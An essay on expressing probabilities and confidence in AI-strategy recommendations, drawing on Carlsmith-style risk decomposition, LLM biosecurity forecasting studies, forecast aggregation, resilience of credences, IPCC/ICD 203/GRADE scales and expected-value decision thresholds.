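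Suppose a candidate in a six-stage contest is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, the chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying that across all six gives 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%. By the fourth stage it is about 90%. Multiplying the six chances, each conditional on surviving the earlier stages, gives the correct answer of 27%, about 17 times as high.

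The same could be true of AI. If APS systems turn out to be hard to control and some have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, humanity is probably not very good at controlling them, so the next step should look more likely than it does today.

Carlsmith replied that an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go right for it to be true. Some events really do require many steps. titotal makes the same point about primaries, where anyone who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led briefly and then dropped out. Carlsmith wrote the three-step version partly to check for the bias, and also restated the argument as a series of ways things turn out fine. His answers were consistent, but he admitted that this was weak evidence because he was so used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

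Other critics object to the choice of outcome to break into steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum wiki entry, contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe, with a later essay by Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* likewise argues for asking how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and says that asking how it avoids catastrophe may bias the estimate downwards. If safety requires three things, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of safety is only 22% and the risk is 78%. This method has the opposite bias, because every extra step makes disaster look more likely. An author who has time should work out the risk both ways, and if one way gives 5% and the other 78%, she doesn't have an estimate yet.

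Estimating the whole claim directly before multiplying anything also helps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who posts as Froolow, reports a survey in which 42 people estimated the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's and the overall probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that someone builds it. The product of the average estimates for the steps was 18.7%, and the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts to some degree, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The products are lower, as the critics would expect, but part of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

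Splitting up a claim doesn't clarify vague wording. Years later, two readers were still arguing about whether 80% was too low for "strong incentives". One took the phrase to mean more than a billion dollars a year in spending, and the other something much larger.

### Asking for the outcome with and without the measure

To estimate how much a recommended action would help, the author needs two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming somebody takes the action and one assuming nobody does.

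The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a study that collected such pairs from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The worry is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could help someone make a biological weapon. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumptions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

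| What the experts assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together they lowered the median by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. A funder can use that figure, but it is the difference between two medians, which may not match the typical expert's own estimate of the difference.

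Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But by April 2025, soon after the survey, the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. This made the 0.3% out of date but not the 1.5%, which the experts had given for that case. Conditional forecasts can stay useful even if the forecasters are badly wrong about whether the condition will come true.

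Still, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is not necessarily the effect of the safeguards. A conditional forecast says what to expect in worlds where a law exists, and those worlds may differ in other ways from worlds without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening laboratory accident in the next year, and that screening always halves the risk of an epidemic:

| | After an accident | Without an accident |
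|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government passes the law | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of an epidemic without the law | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk of an epidemic with the law | 1% | 0.1% |

The accident happened in two-thirds of the worlds with the law, so their average risk is 0.70%. Nearly all the worlds without the law are calm, and their average risk is 0.29%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore report a higher risk if the law passes, and a careless reader would conclude that screening is dangerous. If the government decided by tossing a coin, the risk would be 0.28% with the law and 0.56% without it, and a recommendation should be based on this comparison.

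To estimate a measure's effect on the risk, the author should ask what would happen if somebody adopted it for reasons unrelated to the risk, with everything else unchanged. The institute's question specified what AI could do, which removes one important difference between the cases with and without the measure. But an expert told to assume strict screening laws might also have imagined a generally more careful world, and the forecast would then overstate the safeguards' effect. Even a forecast that isolates a measure's effect is only the forecaster's opinion of that effect.

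A later survey shows how far such opinions can be from a measured effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs, so apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in their access to LLMs.

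The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30% and 40%, though the groups of forecasters were small. The novices used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much newer ones help.

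Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely a large outbreak in 2028 would be if a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. Their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An ordinary conditional forecast is appropriate here because the aim was to find out how much the forecasters would learn from the trial result, which would not itself cause outbreaks.

### Combining several people's numbers

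Suppose the foundation asks two people for the probability of some disaster, and one says 1% and the other 30%. The simplest way to combine their estimates is the arithmetic mean, (1% + 30%) / 2 = 15.5%.

The other common method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The foundation multiplies the two odds, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability:

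1% → 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101

30% → 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.4286

√(0.0101 × 0.4286) = 0.0658

0.0658 / (1 + 0.0658) = 6.2%

The geometric mean of odds combines estimates from *n* people by multiplying their odds and taking the *n*th root. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is a mistake. If two people put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 30%, it gives 5.5% for the disaster and 83.2% for no disaster, and the two should add up to 100%.

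The better method depends on what the numbers represent. The arithmetic mean is right when each number is the true chance in one of two equally likely situations. If one urn has 1 red ball in 100, another has 30 in 100, and a fair coin toss decides which urn someone draws from, the chance of a red ball is exactly 15.5%. A ticket that costs €10 and pays €100 for a red ball is then a good buy, but someone using 6.2%, the geometric mean of the odds, would turn it down. The arithmetic mean is also right for an author who thinks two theories of AI are equally likely to be true, where one implies 1% and the other implies 30%.

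When two forecasters have studied the same question, their figures are imperfect estimates of the same number, not the true chances in different possible worlds. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining their estimates if they are about equally competent. One advantage is that the result is the same whether they hear shared news before or after someone combines their views. If the news triples everyone's odds, the combined figure becomes 16.5% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 30% if they hear the news first and 35% if they hear it afterwards.

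The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that one very confident person can almost decide the result. If the first forecaster had said one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 0.07%, while the arithmetic mean would still be 15%. If she had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other person said. Froolow had to change every 0% in the survey to 1% for this reason.

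The headline result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, 1.6%, depends on the choice of average. Froolow combined the survey answers for the separate steps into many synthetic forecasts and summarised them with a geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%. More than half of them were below 3%, so Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that AI safety researchers have been overestimating the danger.

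The low values come from multiplication. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both equally likely. Half of the eight possible combinations include at least two 10% steps, which puts the risk below 1%. But one combination gives 73%, and the average over all eight is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. Uncertainty about the steps has lowered the median risk but has not changed the mean.

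Critics in the discussion under the essay argued that a bet should depend on the mean. One pointed out that the essay gives a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, already more than 1.6%. I think this shows that 1.6% is too low, on the essay's own numbers, for anyone who wants a single probability to act on.

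Froolow replied that the choice of average was a minor issue, and that people should look at the whole distribution. Suppose a bad electrician wired some of the houses in a neighbourhood, so that each house has a fire risk of either 1% or 50% a year, and the average is 10%. An insurer who can't tell the houses apart should charge for 10%, but an owner would do better to find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to publish the distribution beside the mean. But the argument only applies if the distribution describes something about the world, like the wiring, and Froolow's also reflects disagreement among 42 people.

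### Taking other people's views into account

All these methods of combining estimates depend on each person contributing something new. An independent impression is the credence someone has before deferring to anyone else. An all-things-considered credence also allows for what other people think, including people who seem better informed. If the adviser would give her programme 70% on her own reading of the evidence, but three experienced colleagues say 40%, her all-things-considered credence might be 50%. She should use the 50% to decide what to do, but her colleagues learn more from the 70%.

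Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks most people in the field should focus on short timelines, usually publishes figures closer to his independent impression. He does this to avoid deference cascades, in which people defer to figures that already reflect deference to others. He says taking others' views into account makes his timeline distribution a bit wider and its median a bit later. He also finds it hard to separate his own impression from others' views completely, because he formed it by talking to many people.

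A small example shows the damage a cascade can do. Five researchers look into a new risk. The first would say 20% on her own, and each of the others would say 2%. She publishes first. Each of the others then publishes the midpoint between their own 2% and the average of everything published so far:

| Researcher | Independent impression | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 2% | 11% |
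| Third | 2% | 8.8% |
| Fourth | 2% | 7.6% |
| Fifth | 2% | 6.9% |

The average of the published figures is 10.9%, almost twice the 5.6% average of the independent impressions. A reader sees five researchers who all say at least 6.9% and cannot tell that four of them would have said 2% independently. titotal describes the same effect when a prominent thinker gives an estimate of 5% in the first report on a new danger and that figure gradually becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

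Authors can prevent most of this by saying which kind of number they are giving, or by giving both. Carlsmith came close to doing so. He warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mainly people who worried about it, and that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and he said he had tried to allow for both "hazily" in his figures. A reader who lowers his 5% for the same two reasons would be counting them twice.

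It can be hard to tell whether people agree because the evidence persuaded them or because they influenced each other. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again three months later, 65 of the 77 responded, and their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together. By then they had seen both the results of the trial and one another's forecasts.

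## Showing how firm the number is

Two people each give a probability of 50%. One has tossed a coin 1,000 times, counted 500 heads, and is estimating the chance that the next toss lands heads. The other is estimating the chance that the first company would obey a hypothetical law, never tried by any government, that makes AI companies hand each new model to public inspectors for a month before release.

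Each then sees ten results in a row that go the same way. The coin lands heads ten times, and ten companies obey. If both people started out treating every possible success rate as equally plausible, a simple formula gives their credence that the next try succeeds:

(successes so far + 1) / (tries so far + 2)

For the coin, this goes from 501/1,002, or 50%, to 511/1,012, or 50.5%. For the law, it goes from 1/2 to 11/12, or 92%.

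At the start, the balance of evidence was the same in both cases, since nothing favoured yes over no, but the weight, meaning the amount of evidence, was very different. Keynes wrote about this distinction in 1921. A single percentage expresses only the balance, so it isn't enough even to work out the odds for two tries. Before the ten new results, the chance of two heads in a row was 25%, but the chance that the first two companies would both obey was 1/2 × 2/3, or 33%, because the first company's obedience would be a reason to expect the second's.

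A credence is firm if its holder would not expect it to move much after learning or thinking more. The EA Forum wiki entry *Credal resilience* calls this resilience. Firmness depends on the size of the expected move, not its direction. The adviser gave 70% to her China programme doing more good than harm, and thought a month of research had a 90% chance of moving her to 75% and a 10% chance of moving her to 25%. The average size of her move is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9 percentage points.

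Campos said that his estimates had low resilience, but he said this of all of them together. A reader can't tell whether he would have revised the 90% for community building more readily than the 60% for avoiding publicity.

### Two professions that use two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to combine the judgements of hundreds of scientists. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told lead authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. From these ratings they can form a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is a separate scale, on which words such as "likely" stand for ranges of probability.

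The IPCC's previous report had defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, which made confidence look like a second likelihood scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. They also wanted authors to have high or very high confidence before giving the likelihood of an event. Their instruction not to write "about as likely as not" when authors don't know would rule out the 50% for the inspection law.

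It would also rule out most of the adviser's numbers. She gave a 45% probability that her programme would bring at least 50 more people into AI safety in China. Her evidence is 40 earlier grants, only five of them in China, and her colleagues disagree with her. An IPCC author would probably write, "The programme may bring at least 50 more people into the field (limited evidence, low agreement)." That wording is honest, but it doesn't give a foundation a probability it can use to calculate an expected value.

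The guidance is more useful for conditional claims, because authors rate the condition and what follows from it separately. The adviser could be quite sure that a Chinese developer is more likely to lead if AGI arrives late, but have little idea when it will arrive.

Analysts in US intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. That confidence depends on the evidence, the logic and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgement.

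The two organisations use many of the same words for different probabilities:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| "About as likely as not" (IPCC) or "roughly even chance" (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A US analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The adviser's 45% is on the border between two ICD 203 bands, so she could call her programme's success either "unlikely" or "a roughly even chance". If she chose the second, her entry might become: "There is a roughly even chance that the programme will bring at least 50 more people into the field. We have low confidence in this judgement because few comparable grants were in China. A written commitment from the universities would make success more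 likely." This version keeps a rough probability, and the foundation can see from the last sentence what to watch for.

In practice, separating probability from confidence has been difficult. A 2019 paper released by the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) describes years of confusion about confidence levels. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers didn't understand what the levels meant. One reason was that the same things, such as good sources, lead an analyst to give a more extreme probability and to be more confident in it. The paper treats it as plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but calls the combination of "almost certainly" and low confidence nonsensical.

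A credence near 0% or 100% can't be very soft when we measure firmness in percentage points. Suppose an analyst is 97% sure of an invasion and will learn the truth tomorrow. She has a 97% chance of moving up 3 points and a 3% chance of moving down 97, which averages 5.8 points. Someone at 50% will certainly move 50 points. No other evidence can have a larger expected effect than the truth itself, so these averages are the most that each person can expect to move. For small risks, it makes more sense to state firmness as a factor, because a move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one point but makes the risk ten times as large.

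The idea of giving two ratings is older than the directive. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, partly because people were unhappy with the intelligence the White House was getting. NIU says analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the experiment.

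### What medicine adds

Doctors have a system for grading recommendations, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), whereas the IPCC and ICD 203 scales do not grade them. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and the panel then considers problems such as bias or evidence from a different kind of patient. It grades the recommendation separately. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all fully informed people would choose the treatment, and a conditional one means that most would, but a minority with different values would not.

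The certainty rating measures something close to firmness. The version in the *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of stroke patients rates evidence as low certainty if future work is likely to have a major impact on the estimate.

The strength of a recommendation depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, and what people value. As a general rule, panels make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). The adviser's 40 grants were not a randomised trial, and most were in other countries, so she would write: "We suggest that the foundation pay for the posts rather than keep the money (conditional recommendation, very low certainty)." A board member who cares less about what happens in China could reasonably vote no.

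GRADE allows exceptions. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) lists five situations in which a strong recommendation may rest on weak evidence. One is when the patient's life is in danger and a treatment might help. For a deadly fungal infection, for example, a panel strongly recommended a drug that is certainly more toxic than the alternative but might prevent more deaths.

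A possible catastrophe isn't enough to put a recommendation on AI risk under that exception, because another of the five also involves one. It covers actions with an uncertain benefit and a possible catastrophic harm, and there the strong recommendation is *against* acting. A clumsy programme that turned Chinese researchers against AI safety might belong there.

Panels also make strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence more often than the rules allow. Yao and colleagues found 354 such recommendations in guidelines from American heart and cancer organisations, and only 66 fitted one of the five situations in which the rules permit them. The odds of breaking the rule were about 2.5 times as high for recommendations based on expert consensus as for those based on a review of evidence. Most advice on AI strategy is closer to the consensus kind.

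*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of eight national guidelines, reported a much more favourable result. None of the guidelines had cited an exception, but the researchers could find one afterwards for roughly seven in ten of the 78 strong recommendations they examined, most often the exception for life-threatening or catastrophic situations. Those panels may have had better reasons, or it may be fairly easy to find an exception once the recommendation exists. An adviser who relies on an exception should therefore name it when she makes the recommendation.

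### Fitting firmness into one entry

Most strategy tables don't have room for a panel's assessment, but an author can show firmness in a few words.

An adviser can show how firm a probability is by giving an interval. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI model that might produce inaccurate information. Instead of a 40% chance, an evaluator could give a chance between 25% and 50%, which means at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss. But the reader then doesn't see the 40%, and would probably guess the midpoint, 37.5%. An interval is also ambiguous unless the author explains it. "30% to 60%" could be the range in which the adviser expects her own credence to fall after a month of research, the range in which she thinks a panel of experts would put the probability,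 or just a polite way of saying "about 45%".

A more formal version replaces the single probability with a set of them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability measures. A probability measure assigns a probability to every event under discussion. "Convex" means that if two measures are in the set, every weighted average of them is too, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For one event, the probabilities in such a set form an interval that includes its endpoints, such as 30% to 60%.

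With several events, a set can record how their probabilities are related, which a list of intervals leaves out. Suppose the adviser thinks the Beijing university is exactly twice as likely to accept the money as the Shanghai one, but is unsure how likely either is. She might have 40% to 80% for Beijing and 20% to 40% for Shanghai. If she publishes only these intervals, a reader could combine 40% for Beijing with 40% for Shanghai, which she rules out.

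Betting shows what the set means in practice. With a precise credence of 45%, her fair price is €45 for a ticket that pays €100 if the claim is true. With a set from 30% to 60%, she buys the ticket at €30 or less and sells it at €60 or more. Between those prices, she may do neither.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, prefers to keep the precise number and say how resilient it is. In his example, someone gives a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, and adds that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. She could also predict what better forecasters would say, for instance by giving a 95% interval of 0% to 45% for the estimate of a group of superforecasters. Both claims can be checked, the first by spending the five hours and seeing how far her estimate moves.

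Lewis's proposal only works if the author tells readers what she would learn before revising her estimate. She might give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town she has never heard of. An hour of thinking would hardly change that, but a few seconds online would take it to almost 0% or 100%. For a claim about AI in 2035, she might expect her estimate to move 3 percentage points after a week of reading and 30 after seeing the next two years of progress.

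The risk researcher Terje Aven's method, as Wilson and colleagues explain it, is to give a probability, describe in words the data, methods and assumptions behind it, and rate the strength of that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. The rating helps a decision maker judge whether to go ahead or collect more data first. Even a careful assessor will have to give a weak rating when there is little data on the subject. Wilson and colleagues found that researchers often leave out even simpler information. In the studies they reviewed of fairness in AI hiring tools, 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

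An adviser who writes only "45%, weak knowledge" hasn't said how far her estimate might move, and if she writes only "45%, but I expect to move 18 points", she hasn't said why. A short entry usually has room for both.

### Should the credence itself be a range?

Some philosophers think that people with little evidence should not have a precise credence. Suppose the man from the beginning can choose between a ticket that pays €100 if the first company obeys the inspection law and one that pays €100 if the coin lands heads. He may have no preference. If the coin ticket paid €1 more, he should prefer it if he were exactly 50% sure of both outcomes. But many people would still have no preference, and it's hard to call that a mistake. Their lack of preference makes sense if they have a range of credences that the company will obey the law, instead of a single number.

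Ranges also show weight very directly. The formula for the law and the coin works as if each person had started with two imagined tries, one success and one failure. Suppose we allow every starting point worth two tries, from two failures to two successes. The credence then runs from successes / (tries + 2) to (successes + 2) / (tries + 2):

| | Before the ten new results | After them |
|---|---|---|
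| The coin | 49.9% to 50.1% | 50.4% to 50.6% |
| The law | 0% to 100% | 83% to 100% |

The coin's range is narrow from the start, while the law's range shrinks as companies obey it. That seems to be exactly what an author would want to show.

But the range depends on the choice of two imagined tries. With four, the law's range after ten obedient companies would be 71% to 100%. With no limit on the number, it would still be 0% to 100%, because ten successes barely change an estimate that starts from a million imagined failures. Allowing for every starting opinion therefore means learning nothing from the evidence, and excluding some of them is a judgement about as arbitrary as choosing a single number.

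The philosopher Adam Elga has a different objection. Suppose somebody offers the man two bets, one after the other. The first pays him €15 if the company obeys and costs him €10 if it doesn't. The second costs him €10 if it obeys and pays him €15 if it doesn't. If he takes both, he makes €5 whatever happens. With any precise credence he would want at least one of them, since the first is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%. But if his credence is the whole range from 20% to 70%, each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so he may refuse both and give up a certain €5.

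Defenders of ranges can answer that he should consider the two bets together, or choose by a rule that doesn't depend only on the worst end of the range. Whether that works depends on the decision rule. I don't think Elga's argument is a very damaging objection to writing a range in a report, because the adviser isn't refusing any bets by publishing one. But it is a good reason to give a single number too. If the foundation gets only "30% to 60%", it has to choose a figure for its calculation, even though it knows less about the programme than the adviser does.

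### What words and numbers do to readers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, he later said he had meant about 25%, but President Kennedy took the phrase to mean better odds.

Fixed definitions only partly solve this. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. Readers tend to put "very likely" at around 65% to 75%, although the IPCC means more than 90%. A 2014 study by the same group, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, again found that people's interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They were more accurate when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

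Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently when the consequences seem large. Readers might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different probability in a sentence about human extinction than in one about a delayed research grant. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, sensibly urged AI safety researchers to adopt standard terms for probability ranges, especially in public. But Budescu's results suggest that writers should print the numbers every time they use the terms, not just in a glossary.

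Many people worry that a figure like 45% is more precise than the judgment behind it. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested part of this worry in 2018 with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded the forecasts into broad bands, including bands like those in ICD 203, and calculated how much accuracy the rounding lost. They measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

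Rounding forecasts to seven bands made even mediocre forecasters less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 points significantly hurt only the superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest 5 didn't measurably hurt even them. The losses were small for ordinary forecasters, around 1% of their Brier score.

They were small because writing *q* when the right credence is *p* worsens the expected Brier score by only (*p* − *q*)². For an adviser who rounds 45% to 50%, that is 0.05², or 0.0025. But a one-point difference has the same effect on the score anywhere on the scale, and it may not matter equally to a funder. The biosecurity experts' median estimate of the chance of a large epidemic in 2028 was 0.3% with no assumptions, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. Confusing the two worsens the expected score by only 0.00014, although the expected number of deaths is five times as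 high at 1.5%. ICD 203 has no term for 0.3%, since its lowest band starts at 1%.

Lewis also argues against rounding because other people will use the number in their own calculations. Rounding 12% to 10% makes every later result proportional to the number a sixth too small. If a decision depends on whether the figure is 10% or 12%, he would see that as a reason to study the question further.

The tournament asked questions that the organisers could settle fairly soon, while many strategic claims are about events decades away. Nobody has scored enough of these long-range claims to know whether the difference between 40% and 45% is informative. Even so, rounding wouldn't necessarily help, because it doesn't remove the noise in an estimate.

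Readers could misuse precise numbers even if the numbers are more accurate. A stranger who hears "12.4%" will probably assume that the speaker is an expert. In 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser ran experiments with national security professionals to test whether numbers make officials reckless. They described the probabilities in risky proposals to some participants with numbers and to others with words. Those who got numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more interested in gathering information first.

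The same researchers found that the professionals became more overconfident when they had to put their own probability estimates in numbers, and the least accurate people were affected most. So a precise percentage may be more dangerous for the person who writes it than for the official who reads it. Asking the writer how far she expects her estimate to move at least makes her think about what she doesn't know.

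### A sample entry

The adviser earlier gave an 80% chance that the universities would accept the foundation's money. If they refuse, there is no programme, so her credence in the claim falls to zero. If they accept, it has to rise to 45% / 0.8, or about 56%, for the average to stay at 45%. So their answer will move her credence by an average of 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 45, or about 18 points.

| Part of the entry | What she writes |
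|---|---|
| Recommendation | We suggest paying for the posts rather than keeping the money (conditional) |
| Claim | If the foundation gives $10 million between 2027 and 2030 for AI safety research posts at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, at least 50 more people will be working full time on AI safety in China at the end of 2032 than if it keeps the money |
| Credence | 45%, after taking colleagues' views into account |
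| Firmness | Low. I expect to move about 18 points once the universities answer |
| Basis | Weak: 40 earlier grants, five of them in China, and no direct evidence of how many people would have entered the field anyway |
| What would change it | The universities accept: 56%. They refuse: 0% |

The recommendation in the first row has no percentage because the 45% belongs to the claim below it. The figures in the last row also help readers catch mistakes. If she had written 45% now, 60% if the universities accept and 40% if they refuse, with the same 80% chance of acceptance, the weighted average would be 56% rather than 45%, so she would have to change at least one of the numbers.

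If she had written only "45%", the foundation might have spent its next meeting arguing about whether that was high enough. Because it has the full entry, someone there will probably suggest writing to the universities first.

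## Going from a credence to a decision

Suppose the universities in Beijing and Shanghai agree to take the foundation's money, and the adviser's credence that the programme will bring at least 50 more people into AI safety in China rises from 45% to 56%. A board member asks whether that is high enough. The answer depends on the stakes, as it did with the baker's lease.

Say the board would gladly pay up to $30 million for 50 more people in the field. The programme costs $10 million, so success leaves the foundation $20 million better off. If we assume that a programme that misses its target achieves nothing, failure leaves it $10 million worse off. The expected value of paying is then

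0.56 × $20 million − 0.44 × $10 million = $6.8 million

and the foundation should go ahead. If the board would pay only $15 million for the same 50 people, success is worth $5 million and the sum comes to −$1.6 million, so it should keep the money.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the credence that a recommendation is right, B the benefit of acting if it is, and L the loss from acting if it isn't, both compared with not acting. Acting has the higher expected value if

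p × B > (1 − p) × L

Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (B + L) > L, so the rule is to act when

p > L / (B + L)

The threshold is 10/30, or 33%, for the board that would pay $30 million, and 10/15, or 67%, for the one that would pay $15 million. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so a board that doesn't want to put a dollar value on a researcher can still use the formula. The threshold is 50% only when the benefit and the loss are equal.

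Here are two invented recommendations, with benefits and losses in arbitrary units:

| | Public campaign | Grant for an unproven research idea |
|---|---|---|
| If it goes well | +1 (a little more support for regulation) | +30 (a new way to test AI models) |
| If it goes badly | −10 (a friendly ministry turns hostile) | −1 (the money is gone) |
| Credence that it goes well | 80% | 10% |
| Threshold | 10/11 = 91% | 1/31 = 3% |
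| Expected value | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 | 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1 = +2.1 |

A funder who went by confidence alone would run the campaign and turn down the grant, and would be wrong about both.

The formula can also show how large the benefit must be to justify acting. At a credence of 10%, it must be more than nine times the loss. The grant is therefore worth making if the new testing method is worth more than 9, even if people disagree that it is worth exactly 30. The 10% is the weaker part of the case, because someone who backs long shots needs to tell 10% from 1%, and at 1% the grant has an expected value of −0.69.

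### The option most likely to be best

The board may also have to choose between two programmes. Suppose the first has a 70% chance of doing better than the second by 1 unit and a 30% chance of doing worse by 5 units. On average, the first does 0.8 units worse, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. The board should choose the second programme, even though the first would probably do better.

With more options, the best choice can even be one that is certain not to come first. Imagine three research agendas, each of which pays off only if AGI turns out to work in one particular way, and a training programme that is useful in every case:

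| | Case 1 (40%) | Case 2 (35%) | Case 3 (25%) | Chance of being best | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 4 |
| Agenda 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Agenda 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Training programme | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0% | 8 |

So a percentage that means "this will do more good than any of the alternatives" is a poor basis for choosing between them.

Health economists have worked on this problem for decades, because health services have to decide which treatments to fund before they are sure which are best. The usual statistical approach is to test whether a new treatment's advantage is significant, meaning that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the treatments were equally good. If it isn't significant, the health service keeps the old treatment. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, objected that this standard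 is arbitrary. Patients will get one treatment or the other, so the service should choose the one with the higher expected net benefit, which is the value of the health gained minus the cost.

Suppose a new treatment's estimated net benefit is £1,000 per patient higher than the old one's, with a standard error of £1,000. The difference fails the usual significance test. But if the errors follow a bell curve and there was no earlier evidence, the new treatment has an 84% chance of being better, and keeping the old one costs an expected £1,000 per patient. For Claxton, the uncertainty matters to a separate decision, whether to pay for more research. But the first decision can affect the second. If approving a treatment makes it hard to recruit patients for further trials, a health service may have a good reason to delay approval.

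Health economists often show uncertainty with a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. To make one, they simulate many pairs of extra cost and extra health benefit that fit the data. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* explains that the curve gives the share of these pairs that are acceptable at each price a health service might pay for one more unit of health. The curve shows how often an option wins but not by how much, so the option with the highest curve is not necessarily the one to choose.

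Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher introduced the cost-effectiveness frontier to deal with this in *Representing uncertainty* (2001). For each price, the analyst finds the option with the highest expected net benefit and plots the probability that it is actually the best. In the example with three agendas, the frontier would show the training programme, with a 0% probability of being the best. A health service can then see which option to choose and how likely it is that another would have turned out better.

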